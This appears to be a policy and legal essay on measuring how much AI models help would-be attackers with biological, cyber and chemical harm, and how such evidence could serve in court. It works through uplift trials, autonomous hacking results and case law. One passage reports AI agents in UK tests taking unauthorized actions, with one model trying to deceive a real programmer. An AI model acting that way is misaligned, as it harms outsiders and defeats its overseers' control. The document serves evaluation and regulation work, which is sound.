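Suppose a regulator wants evidence that a model adds less than 6.6 percentage points to a baseline success rate of 6.6%. If the model has no effect, a trial with about 175 people per group would have an 80% chance of passing a one-sided 5% test. If the model multiplies the success rate by 1.42, the pooled estimate for a typical task at Active Site, the same chance would require about 620 people per group, because the true gain is closer to the limit. A developer with a moderately helpful model would therefore pay more to show that the model is below the threshold.

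Equivalence testing also requires a legislature or regulator to choose the bound, because no trial can show that a gain is too small to be "significant" or "material" until somebody defines those words numerically.

### The case against formal tests

Romero-Severson and colleagues reject much of this approach. They argue that formal hypothesis testing "does not make sense for uplift studies", because participants differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure. They would instead record what people do at each stage, including the mistakes they make and how they respond to the model's errors. In their view, regulators don't currently face a go/no-go decision that depends on one unambiguous answer.

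One proposed rule of thumb for a trial's size is to divide 1 by the probability that an attacker would give up after a failed attempt. If a dedicated attacker has a 1% chance of giving up, the group with access to the model would need at least 100 people, because researchers want to observe uplift that happens about 1% of the time. But an attacker's chance of giving up is different from the model's success rate. Even if the model enabled exactly 1% of people to succeed, a group of 100 would contain no such success 37% of the time. Researchers would need about 300 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

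Their argument is stronger when the aim is to find out how uplift happens. Hong and colleagues learned from participants' transcripts that the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences and materials, which no P value could have shown. But a legal threshold requires a yes-or-no decision. Differences between participants mean the groups must be larger, but the comparison is still meaningful because random assignment spreads those differences between the groups. A court would still need a measurement of any gain, and could use the descriptive evidence to understand it.

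### Money, staff and time

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 320 people per group would cost about $8 million, and one with 2,300 per group about $57 million. Those figures are probably too high, because many costs don't grow with the number of participants, but finding thousands of novices and enough laboratory space would be difficult whatever the budget.

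METR, which helped run the trial, considers staffing a greater obstacle than money, especially finding people who can manage operations. The work took a team of four more than a year. METR also points out that two leading sets of biology test questions for AI models cost an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million. Developers can reuse such questions on each new model, although models now often surpass experts' scores within months.

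Timing is harder to fix because companies usually have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and the planned release, while a rigorous trial can take many weeks even after researchers have designed it and recruited participants. Four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. METR therefore proposes running trials about twice a year, or continuously with new recruits, and using them to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model.

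Under this schedule, a company might release a model months before anyone learns how much it helps novices. METR accepts that only if the company can still tighten the safeguards afterward and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, so a trial six months later would be too late.

### What an old model's result shows about a new one

If a trial shows that one model gives substantial uplift, a later model that is at least as capable and refuses no more often probably will too. A finding of little uplift is much weaker evidence about a stronger successor. Hong and colleagues caution against using their results to estimate the worst case for frontier models, because both the models and novices' skill at using them will change.

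Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift for new models from their scores on standard tests. Researchers would fit an equation to past trials:

U = β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ

Each BM is a score on one test, and each β measures how strongly that score predicts the uplift ratio U. Developers would run a new human trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift exceeded a set limit. But data are scarce. The review by Vaccaro and colleagues contains only nine uplift ratios, from several written tasks and none from a laboratory. Active Site's trial adds a laboratory result, but it also shows how poorly high test scores can predict what novices achieve there.

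Researchers could compare trials of different models more directly if they kept the tasks, materials and scoring the same. They would still need to repeat the internet-only arm occasionally, because the web and people's skills change. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that practitioners are developing shared task libraries and evaluation systems that record which version they used.

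A legal threshold usually applies to one developer's model, whereas Active Site's participants could switch between models from three companies. To measure each company's contribution, researchers would need a group for each company as well as an internet-only group. With 320 people per group, the trial would need 1,280 participants to find out whether any of the three companies' models doubles a novice's chances.

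## Cyber and chemical harm, where the biology trial does not transfer

Researchers can test hacking ability much more cheaply than biological ability. A simulated computer network works much like a real one, nobody gets hurt when an attack on it succeeds, and researchers can reset it and start again the same day. The outcome is easy to observe because the attacker either reaches the protected data or doesn't. In many of these tests, the model carries out the whole attack without a human attacker.

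### A 32-step attack in simulation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The attacker begins with access to one part of the network and must complete 32 steps across about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the simulated attack The Last Ones, succeeding in 3 of 10 runs and averaging 22 steps, according to AISI. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* raised the GPT-5.5 figure to 3 of 10 and reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had succeeded in 6 of 10. The newer version also completed a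 second, previously unsolved simulated attack in 3 of 10 runs. AISI does not appear to have published a result on The Last Ones for GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model OpenAI released in September.

Ten runs are too few to rank the two models. If they were equally capable, chance would still produce a gap at least as wide as 6 to 3 about 37% of the time. About 40 runs per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true success rates of 30% and 60%. AISI reports that one run of Claude Opus 4.6 costs about $85. At that price, 40 runs would cost about $3,400 per model, a tiny fraction of the cost of Active Site's laboratory trial.

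Extra runs would only make the estimate for this one network more precise. The network has no security staff, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alerts, so the models might do much worse against a well-defended company. They might also do better than 6 in 10 on the same network with a larger computing budget, since AISI found that performance would probably keep improving beyond the limit it set.

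### Why OpenAI called Astra Critical

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the top level in its Preparedness Framework. By 1 September the company had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, as explained in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things:

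- find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention
- plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal

Neither condition compares people with and without the model. To test the first, OpenAI's experts gave Astra a goal, the target's source code and standard tools, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra produced a working attack on a widely used browser after 29 hours. The experts then realized that this copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to get past them. Astra also broke the security of an operating system within 12 hours.

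Results from outside testing were more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real systems, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI notes that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target and that Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. A lawyer could argue that a browser and an operating system aren't "many" systems, or that OpenAI and Irregular mean different things by "hardened". The two sides in a case could therefore agree on which attacks worked but disagree about whether the threshold was met.

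A successful attack can also overstate a model's skill. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by recalling a different published one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than its predecessor.

### What uplift means when the model works alone

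If a novice only has to type a goal, the novice's success rate with the model is close to the model's own. A novice would almost never complete a 32-step attack unaided, so the risk difference for the newer Mythos Preview would be nearly 60 percentage points. In practice the difference would probably be smaller, because AISI's specialists set up the runs and real users face safeguards.

A skilled hacker might succeed at the same attack every time without AI. The risk difference would then be zero or negative, even though the model saves 20 hours of work. The hacker could also run ten copies of the model at once and expect about six successes. Experts therefore gain mostly speed and scale, which comparing success rates per attempt would not measure.

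One possible baseline for a model that works alone is the time a skilled person needs. AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take experts 16 minutes. A judge can easily understand such a figure, and it doesn't change when a competitor releases a new model. But AISI timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest. Mythos Preview also completed all six tasks longer than eight hours on every attempt, so the tests can no longer measure its limit.

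Another baseline is existing software, since security professionals already use automated tools to search for known flaws. OpenAI made this kind of comparison in biology, with a threshold of beating a free DNA-design program 90% of the time. Astra beat it 11% of the time. Such a comparison shows whether a model adds anything for someone who can already use the software, which many novices can't.

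Developers most often compare a model with its predecessor, but the result depends on the test. Astra solved 2.5 times as many of Irregular's challenges as GPT-5.6 Sol, while on an internal OpenAI test Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke 1, a tenfold difference. A statute that used this baseline would therefore also have to name the test. Open-weight models are an even less stable baseline. AISI found that the best ones performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, so a closed model might exceed a threshold based on open-weight models in January and fall below it by August without changing.

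Expert time seems the best of these for a law about autonomous attacks. But it would set a capability threshold, which would not measure how much the model helps a person who stays involved. OpenAI's experts point out that a human researcher usually directs an AI agent and keeps it from pursuing dead ends, so a model tested alone may do worse than an expert working with it.

Comparisons of people with and without AI are harder to find for hacking than for biology. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported a test of 62 employees, half of them experts in offensive security. They attempted one hacking challenge with only the internet, then a similar one with both the internet and Meta's Llama 3 model. Neither novices nor experts improved significantly. But everyone did the challenges in the same order, so practice or a harder second challenge could have distorted the comparison.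 The result also shows little about models released two years later. A better design would also test the model alone, as Zhang and colleagues did in biology.

### Defenders use the same skill

To secure its software, a company has to find the flaws an attacker would find, and often has to build a working attack to learn how serious a flaw is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers find 15 usable flaws in a program each year and could find 100 with a new model. If the program's maker uses the model first and fixes 90 of those flaws, attackers are left with 10, fewer than before. If the maker fixes only 50, they are left with 50. An uplift trial would give the same ratio in both cases, about 6.7 (100 divided by 15).

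Whether a model increases attacks depends partly on who gets it first. Anthropic initially restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, but Axios reported within a month that the advantage was disappearing faster than expected because GPT-5.5 was nearly as good. Open-weight models may follow several months later, without enforceable safeguards.

Developers also can't easily remove the dangerous skill and keep the useful one. Anthropic did not specifically train Claude Opus 5 for cyber tasks and attributes its cyber ability to general improvement. A law that banned models above a cyber threshold would therefore probably ban the best programming assistants too.

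Companies have instead restricted access. Anthropic lets anyone use Claude Fable 5.1 to look for flaws in source code but blocks riskier work and, with it, some harmless requests. Only vetted users get Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers and conceded that its safeguards would obstruct some legitimate work. A threshold that triggers access controls suits cyber better than one that forbids release, but a regulator would then have to judge both what the model can do and how well the company vets its users.

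### The cyber clause and its gap

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the shared state definition of catastrophic risk covers a cyberattack only if the model engages in "conduct with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". That seems to leave out attacks that a hacker directs himself.

The rest of the text supports that reading. For weapons, SB 53 covers a model "providing expert-level assistance", but for cyberattacks it covers only a model that engages in the conduct itself. The vetoed SB 1047 had also covered a model that gave precise instructions for a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and SB 53 has no such wording. The EU's Code of Practice is broader because its definition of cyber risk includes significantly lowering the barriers for malicious actors.

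The statute is less clear about a hacker who gives the model a goal and checks on it occasionally, and it doesn't define "meaningful" or "cyberattack". In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation, for instance to approve moving from scouting a target to breaking in.

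A developer would argue that those approvals were meaningful intervention, since people made the most important decisions. The state could answer that the definition requires only an incident "involving" a model that engages in unsupervised conduct. If the model broke into a system while nobody was watching, the break-in might qualify even if a person later chose which files to steal. I think the developer's argument is stronger if a person approved each break-in, and the state's is stronger if the person only set the goal. The campaign probably would not have met the definition anyway, because nothing Anthropic reported suggests more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

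The clause fits accidents during testing more easily. In July 2026 AISI ran 122 tests of seven models, and AI agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of the tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Mythos 5 tried to deceive a real programmer. Nobody had told the agents to attack outsiders, and staff could have intervened but didn't know what was happening, so they were hardly supervising in a meaningful way. Misuse uplift played no part in these incidents or in the break-in at Hugging Face that month.

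The gap matters more after an attack than before one. A developer has to plan for any foreseeable unsupervised attack on the required scale, and a safeguard that stops a criminal from giving Astra a one-line goal will often also stop a criminal who supervises closely. As models become more autonomous, more misuse will also fall within the clause. But if a hacker directs a model through every stage of an attack that causes $2 billion in damage, and the definition of catastrophic risk doesn't cover it, the resulting harm isn't a "critical safety incident" on that ground and the developer may have no duty to report it. If the model carried out a similar attack alone, the developer would have to report it within 15 days in California and, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), within 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

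### Chemical weapons

There is little public evidence on chemical uplift. No one appears to have published a controlled trial of whether a model helps people do the laboratory work for a chemical weapon, even with a safe proxy task. Gupta and colleagues included chemical weapons in their comparison of written plans but did not confirm material uplift for them.

Anthropic ran a smaller comparison for Mythos 5, in which seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. Working separately, they wrote plans involving a new chemical agent, and outside experts graded the results. The system card describes the uplift over the internet-only group as significant and the overall uplift as moderate, but doesn't give scores for the two groups. Ten people are too few for a precise estimate. If the model made no difference and five of the ten wrote a workable plan, all five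 would be in the group with the model about 8% of the time by chance.

The card also calls these chemists "non-expert", presumably because they had no experience with weapons. But they had doctorates, and Anthropic's CB-1 threshold concerns people with much less training. Their result doesn't show what a recent graduate could do, especially as Anthropic found that users with more expertise got more out of the model.

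Specialists who probed Mythos 5 rated its help with chemical weapons at or near the level of a specialist, higher than the typical rating for biology. They also found arithmetic errors and invented quantities that the model presented as confidently as real ones. Following its instructions for larger-scale production would still have required trained chemists. These findings are expert opinions about the model's answers, and there was no comparison group to show what the same people could have found elsewhere.

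OpenAI's evidence is less direct. The company treats Astra as High in a combined biological and chemical category, but prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for both. An attorney general alleging chemical uplift would therefore find virology and protein-design scores in the system card, but no scores from chemical tests.

Materials may limit chemical attacks more than information does. A pathogen can reproduce, so a small sample may be enough, but a chemical attacker has to make or obtain the entire quantity and handle it without being poisoned. Governments monitor many of the relevant substances under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 30% chance of finding a sound method, a 5% chance of getting enough material and a 20% chance of handling and releasing it successfully:

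0.30 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.3%

If a model raises the first figure to 90%, the overall chance triples to 0.9%. If stricter checks on buyers then cut the second figure from 5% to 1%, the overall chance drops to 0.18%, lower than before the model existed. The calculation assumes that the model doesn't help with the other two steps, which may be too optimistic. Anthropic's specialists said that planning how to acquire materials was among the areas where Mythos 5 helped most. A trial that measured only chemical knowledge would miss both that help and how often suppliers turn such buyers away.

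## From a trial result to legal proof

Researchers usually check whether a trial's P value is below 0.05, while a civil court has to decide whether a claim is more likely true than not. These are different questions, so the 0.05 threshold is not a stricter version of the civil standard, even though it looks like one.

A P value is the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the model made no difference. A court instead has to judge how likely it is that the model makes a difference, given that result.

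Bloomberg Law's *Trapped in the Matrixx* (2011) illustrates the gap with a bag of 100 coins. One coin has tails on both sides, and each of the other 99 lands on tails 30% of the time. Someone draws a coin at random, flips it twice and gets two tails. One of the 99 would do that 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so the P value is 0.09. It is tempting to conclude that the coin is 91% likely to be the two-tailed one. In fact the probability is only about 10%, because there was just one such coin in the bag:

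0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 0.10

Two economists made this mistake in a Supreme Court brief, claiming that a P value of 9% meant 10-to-1 odds that a drug's side effect was real.

A P value can also make an effect look less likely than it is. Active Site's result for growing cells just missed significance, with a P value of 0.059. Yet a simple calculation that initially favors no particular success rate for either group puts the probability that the models helped with this task at about 96%. That easily meets the civil standard, although a judge should ask why the state chose this task out of five.

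The same calculation gives only about 37% for the outcome the researchers had registered in advance, completing all three core tasks, because four people with models succeeded and five people without them did. The state would lose on that figure. Hong and colleagues' pooled analysis puts the probability of some gain at 77.8% for the core tasks together and 85.5% for a typical task, either of which would be enough for the state to win. The two sides would therefore argue mainly about whether to trust the pooled analysis, which the researchers chose after the registered comparison proved uninformative.

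### The size of gain decides the case

The 85.5% is the probability of any gain at all, even a trivial one. A law that requires a "material" or "significant" contribution presumably requires more. The published interval for a typical task, 0.74 to 2.62, allows a rough estimate of the probability of larger gains. Suppose that the uncertainty about the risk ratio follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 1.42 in the middle. The width of the interval gives the curve's standard deviation:

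σ = (ln 2.62 − ln 0.74) ÷ (2 × 1.96) ≈ 0.32

The probability that the true ratio exceeds a given figure r is then:

1 − Φ((ln r − ln 1.42) ÷ 0.32)

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given value. For any gain at all (r = 1), the formula gives 86%, close to the published 85.5%. The other figures in the table are approximations, and those for large gains are the least reliable.

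| Gain the law requires | Approximate probability | More likely than not? |
|---|---|---|
| Any gain | 85.5% (published) | Yes |
| 1.2 times | 70% | Yes |
| 1.5 times | 43% | No |
| 2 times | 14% | No |
| 3 times | 1% | No |

The pooled result would favor the state if a statute required a gain of 20%, but the developer if it required a doubling. The outcome changes at a required ratio of about 1.4. If the statute required only a "material" gain, without a figure, the judge would have to choose one, and that choice would decide the case.

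The probabilities also depend on what an expert believed before the trial. Hong and colleagues used starting assumptions that favored no particular answer. The specialists surveyed beforehand had expected models to more than double success on the core tasks. An expert who started from that forecast would put the chance of a doubling higher than one who relied on the trial data alone. According to METR, several people lowered their estimates of the risk somewhat because of the result. Both sides could truthfully cite the trial in court, the developer to show that it had reassured specialists and the state to show that the models probably helped.

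### When a company calls a result insignificant

Developers can't dismiss evidence just because it isn't statistically significant. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), investors accused the maker of Zicam, a cold remedy, of hiding reports that users had lost their sense of smell. Medical professionals and researchers had told the company about more than ten such patients, but it publicly called the reports "completely unfounded and misleading". In court, it argued that the reports could not be material unless there were enough of them to be statistically significant.

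All nine justices disagreed. Justice Sotomayor explained that researchers may never collect enough data on a rare harm, and that ethics may rule out a randomized trial. Regulators also act without statistically significant data, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did in 2009 when it warned the company about Zicam, citing 130 reports and some published research. She wrote that statistical significance was relevant but would not decide every case.

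Her reasons apply to misuse uplift, since few novices finish a hard laboratory task and nobody can run a trial of a real attack. But the Court decided only whether the investors' complaint could proceed, which depended on what a reasonable investor would want to know. It declined to define reliable evidence of causation. Bloomberg Law recommends reading the decision narrowly, because reports that would worry an investor don't prove that a drug harmed anyone. A state can cite *Matrixx* against a developer who claims a statistically insignificant result is no evidence, but the state must still produce enough evidence to win.

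The decision is most useful for the state laws' ban on materially false or misleading statements. Suppose a developer announces that its trial "found no uplift" after a result like Active Site's. It could defend that statement by citing the registered outcome. But readers would probably conclude that the model doesn't help novices, while the developer's own analysts think it probably does. By the reasoning in *Matrixx*, the missing estimate could be material even though the main result was not statistically significant. The developer could avoid the problem by publishing the interval, which would show that the trial had not excluded a doubling.

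### What an expert may tell the court

In federal court, a judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's opinion. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), a case about whether a morning sickness drug caused birth defects, the Supreme Court told judges to examine the expert's method, including whether anyone has tested it, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it gives wrong answers, and whether specialists accept it. The current test, in Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, requires the expert to have enough data, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the facts. Some judges had been leaving those questions to the jury, so a December 2023 amendment stated explicitly that the side offering the expert must show the judge that the opinion more likely than not meets the rule's requirements.

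Judges examined the data behind expert opinions even before *Daubert*. In a 1985 case over Agent Orange, the herbicide American forces used in Vietnam, the judge excluded the plaintiffs' experts. According to Schachtman Law (2011), a lawyer's blog, he explained that a court must reject an opinion based entirely on data too unreliable for any reasonable expert to use. A court admits the expert's opinion rather than the study itself, as Schachtman Law notes, so an expert can't justify a bad inference by citing a good trial.

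An expert could probably describe Active Site's results in court easily, because they came from a randomized trial with a registered outcome and blind grading. Four of the 76 people in the internet-only arm admitted to occasionally using AI tools, but excluding them didn't change any conclusion. Judges usually leave a flaw that small to cross-examination.

The expert would have more trouble extending the results to another model or another group. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Supreme Court allowed judges to exclude an expert's opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too wide. A judge might therefore exclude testimony about a trained biologist using a 2026 model if it relied on a trial of novices using 2025 models. The developer's expert would face the same objection when citing the 2025 result to show that a newer model is safe.

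State attorneys general would normally sue in state court, where the federal rule doesn't apply. New York and Illinois courts still use an older test, which depends on whether specialists generally accept a new scientific method. Specialists generally accept randomized trials, but they disagree about how far success at a safe proxy task predicts success at an attack. California judges also examine the reasoning behind an expert's opinion. Agencies are not bound by these tests when they make rules, so they can consider evidence that a court might exclude.

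### Suggestive evidence in the hands of an agency

The Clean Air Act of 1970 allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. In 1973 the agency ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline, although no study had proved that lead from car exhaust alone was making people ill. Two of the three judges on a federal appeals panel threw out the rule, as described in Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline* (2011).

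The full D.C. Circuit restored the rule in 1976, in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The majority interpreted "endanger" to include a significant risk of harm, so the agency could act before anyone was hurt. The judges allowed the EPA to combine many inconclusive studies that pointed to the same conclusion, and did not demand "rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" (quoted in Environmental Law Reporter, 2011). They also reasoned that a small chance of a great harm can endanger the public as much as a large chance of a lesser one.

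An agency with similar powers over AI could combine the evidence on uplift in the same way. It could consider the fourfold gain on computer-based tasks, the faster progress in Active Site's laboratory, and the transcripts in which models gave novices bad advice that newer models no longer give. None of these findings alone proves that a current model enables attacks, but together they might justify a precaution.

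But the *Ethyl* majority gave specific reasons for its tolerance. Congress had written a precautionary law, the science was uncertain, and an expert administrator had made the decision. California's attorney general has no comparable expertise in biology and would be asking a court to penalize a company for past conduct. *Ethyl* would therefore support a rule from New York's AI office more than a penalty suit under SB 53.

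### One in a thousand and one in a billion

Four years later, the U.S. Supreme Court limited how far an agency can rely on precaution. *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), usually called the Benzene case, concerned the limit on benzene, which causes leukemia, in workplace air. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered the limit from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA assumed that no exposure was safe and left the industry to prove otherwise.

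The Court struck down the new limit. Justice Stevens, in the lead opinion, wrote that OSHA first had to show that long-term exposure at the old limit more likely than not posed a significant risk. He said that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from inhaling gasoline vapors significant. He left the agency to choose a threshold between these figures, which differ by a factor of a million. He also allowed OSHA to use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

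OSHA might have met this test if it had tried. An industry witness had estimated at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, that comes to at most 15 deaths, or 1 in 2,000 workers. That is half of Stevens's higher figure of 1 in 1,000. But OSHA had never found that a risk of that size was significant. It adopted the same limit again in 1987, this time with estimates of the risk.

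Only three justices, including Stevens, endorsed the part of the opinion about the burden of proof. Justice Powell, who joined most of the rest, thought OSHA could rely on expert testimony if the agency showed that nobody could reasonably estimate the risk in numbers. His view matters for misuse uplift because there are few real attacks to count.

Stevens's test involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse in an uplift case. OSHA had to be more than 50% sure that a significant risk existed, but the risk itself could be far smaller than 50%. The states' shared definition of catastrophic risk covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to mass harm. An attorney general could argue that a 14% chance that a model doubles attackers' success is itself a material risk. The same 14% would not meet a company threshold that requires the model to double success.

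A developer would answer that the 14% measures researchers' uncertainty about novices doing safe tasks, while Stevens was discussing a worker's chance of dying. The state would have to estimate how many people will attempt an attack, and how often they fail for other reasons, to turn the 14% into a chance of death. The developer is right, but the state would still have an easier case under a "risk" standard than under a threshold based on the gain alone.

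### Who decides what "material" means

In *Ethyl*, the D.C. Circuit gave "great deference" to the EPA's interpretation of "will endanger". A federal court would no longer do so. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means and overruled a 1984 decision that had required them to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of unclear wording. Judges may still find the agency's view persuasive, and they still defer to its findings of fact.

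Suppose Congress required safeguards for any model that gives "material" help with a biological weapon. A federal agency might find that a certain model makes novices 1.5 times as likely to succeed, and conclude that this help is material. A court would review the 1.5 estimate leniently if the agency had adequate evidence for it, but would decide independently whether a gain of that size can be material. That decision may settle the case, and a judge is probably worse prepared to make it than the people who ran the trials.

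Congress can avoid this by expressly authorizing the agency to define the term, because under *Loper Bright* judges must respect such a delegation within its limits. An instruction to set a numerical threshold and revise it every two years would be clearer than the word "material" alone. State courts follow their own rules on deference. California's judges already interpret statutes independently and weigh an agency's view according to the circumstances.

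### Who loses when the trial is inconclusive

The side with the burden of proof loses if it doesn't produce enough evidence. The state normally has that burden when it sues for a penalty, but a legislature could require developers to prove that their models are below the threshold. The table applies different rules to Active Site's pooled result for a typical task, using the approximate probabilities above.

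| Rule | Probability that the claim is true | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| The state must show some gain, more likely than not | 85.5% | State |
| The state must show some gain with 95% probability | 85.5% | Developer |
| The state must show at least a doubling, more likely than not | 14% | Developer |
| The developer must show less than a doubling, more likely than not | 86% | Developer |
| The developer must show less than a doubling with 95% probability | 86% | State |
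| The developer must show less than a tripling with 95% probability | 99% | Developer |

If the threshold is that the models double novices' success and the standard is "more likely than not", the developer wins whichever side has the burden of proof. Moving the burden to the developer changes the outcome only if the law also requires much more certainty. If it requires 95% probability, the side with the burden loses, because the trial can neither establish nor rule out a doubling at that level.

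If nobody has run a trial, the burden of proof matters even under the ordinary standard. A state that must prove uplift then loses by default, so a developer has little legal reason to pay for a study that might produce evidence against it. If the developer must prove the absence of uplift, it has to run a trial large enough to give a clear answer. American drug companies are in this position, because they must show that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it. In the Benzene case, Stevens noted that Congress had put the burden on industry for some toxic substances. Because the workplace safety law was silent on the question, he inferred that OSHA had the usual burden. A court would probably read silence in an AI statute the same way.

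If developers had to exclude uplift with near-certainty, a harmless model could fail because the trial was too small, and small companies could not afford a large one. A legislature could instead divide the burden of proof. The state would first have to show a credible sign of danger, such as the model outscoring experts on practical virology questions. The developer would then have to show that novices gain less than the threshold. A federal appeals court did something similar for vinyl chloride in 1975. According to Environmental Law Reporter, once the government had proved the danger to workers, the court in effect left the industry to prove that it could not meet the new standard.

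### "Cannot rule out"

Some developers already put the burden of proof on themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without determining that the model required them, because it could no longer clearly rule out the risk. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement about Astra was similar. METR recommends building safeguards before a trial shows that they are needed, because recent safeguards probably took teams of engineers months to develop.

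An attorney general can't treat such a statement as a confession, because a company that sees a 14% chance of a doubling can honestly say it can't rule one out, even though the state could not prove one. The statement is much more useful to the state if the company's published framework promises safeguards whenever the company can't rule out uplift. The state could then use the company's announcement to prove that the promise applied, and would only have to show that the safeguards were missing.

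A developer that expects to be sued on those terms may stop making the announcements, or rewrite its framework so that the duty begins only when it "determines" that a model has reached the threshold. A legislature could prevent this by making the "cannot rule out" test a statutory trigger for safeguards. The statute would have to specify what size of gain must be ruled out and with what confidence, because no trial can rule out every possible gain.

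### Thresholds that require evidence of a whole attack

Proving that a model has crossed certain thresholds may be almost impossible. Anthropic's CB-2 covers a project to make a novel weapon, from design to deployment, and nobody can ethically test all of that. Even Active Site's eight-week trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and its participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project. Anyone who claims that a model has crossed such a threshold needs evidence about every stage, so an opponent can rebut the claim by showing that the evidence for one stage is weak.

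Suppose an attack has five stages, and the state shows with 85% probability that the model is good enough at each one. If the stages are independent, the probability that it is good enough at all five is:

0.85^5 ≈ 44%

The state would have a convincing case on each stage and still lose overall, because it would need a probability of about 87% on every stage to reach even odds on all of them together.

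If a model that is good at one stage tends to be good at the others, the calculation overstates the problem, and the overall probability could be as high as 85%. A developer can also fairly point to the weak stage, because an attacker who can't get the materials can't carry out the attack. But a developer that waits for evidence on every stage may not get it until someone has attempted an attack.

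A better approach is to add earlier triggers based on results that researchers can measure, with the margin fixed before the trial. At Active Site, novices with models grew cells about six days sooner than those without, with a P value of 0.02. A framework that required action when a model saved novices five days on that task would have given an auditor a specific result to check, although the true saving could be smaller than the estimate. The drawback is false alarms, since cancer researchers and vaccine makers grow cells every day and help with that task is mostly harmless. Such a trigger is therefore a better reason for further testing and closer monitoring than for a ban on release.

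## Case-by-case review: the precedent of dual-use research of concern

A legislature could also leave the threshold unstated and have experts judge each case. US authorities have reviewed some biological research this way since 2012. They look for dual-use research of concern (DURC), life-science research that someone could directly misapply to cause serious harm. The reviewers face nearly the same question as a court in an uplift case, which is how much the results would help an attacker, but no policy has defined how much help is unacceptable.

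The approach grew out of a 2004 report by a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink. The committee listed seven kinds of experiment that experts should discuss before anyone carries them out, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or a vaccine ineffective. It also proposed a national advisory board, which the government created as the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. The board first recommended withholding part of a paper in 2011.

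### The bird flu papers

The H5N1 bird flu virus had killed an estimated 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily from person to person, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025). In 2011 two teams funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reported making versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin sent its paper to *Nature*. Both teams wanted to know whether the wild virus could acquire this ability by itself.

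The government asked the board for advice, and in December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. The recommendation was not binding, and the government could only ask the journals to follow it. The editors were willing to wait if officials found a way to give the full papers to scientists who needed them.

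Ten days after the recommendation became public, three NIH leaders defended the research in the *Washington Post*. One of them, Anthony Fauci, later wrote that nature was more likely than a laboratory to start a pandemic, and that the benefits outweighed the risks. Wain-Hobson objects in *The Fauci factor* that nobody had done a risk-benefit analysis before the controversy began. He is a virologist who opposes such experiments, but his complaint points to a weakness in the arrangement, because NIH had paid for the research, its leaders were defending it in public, and its staff ran the advisory board.

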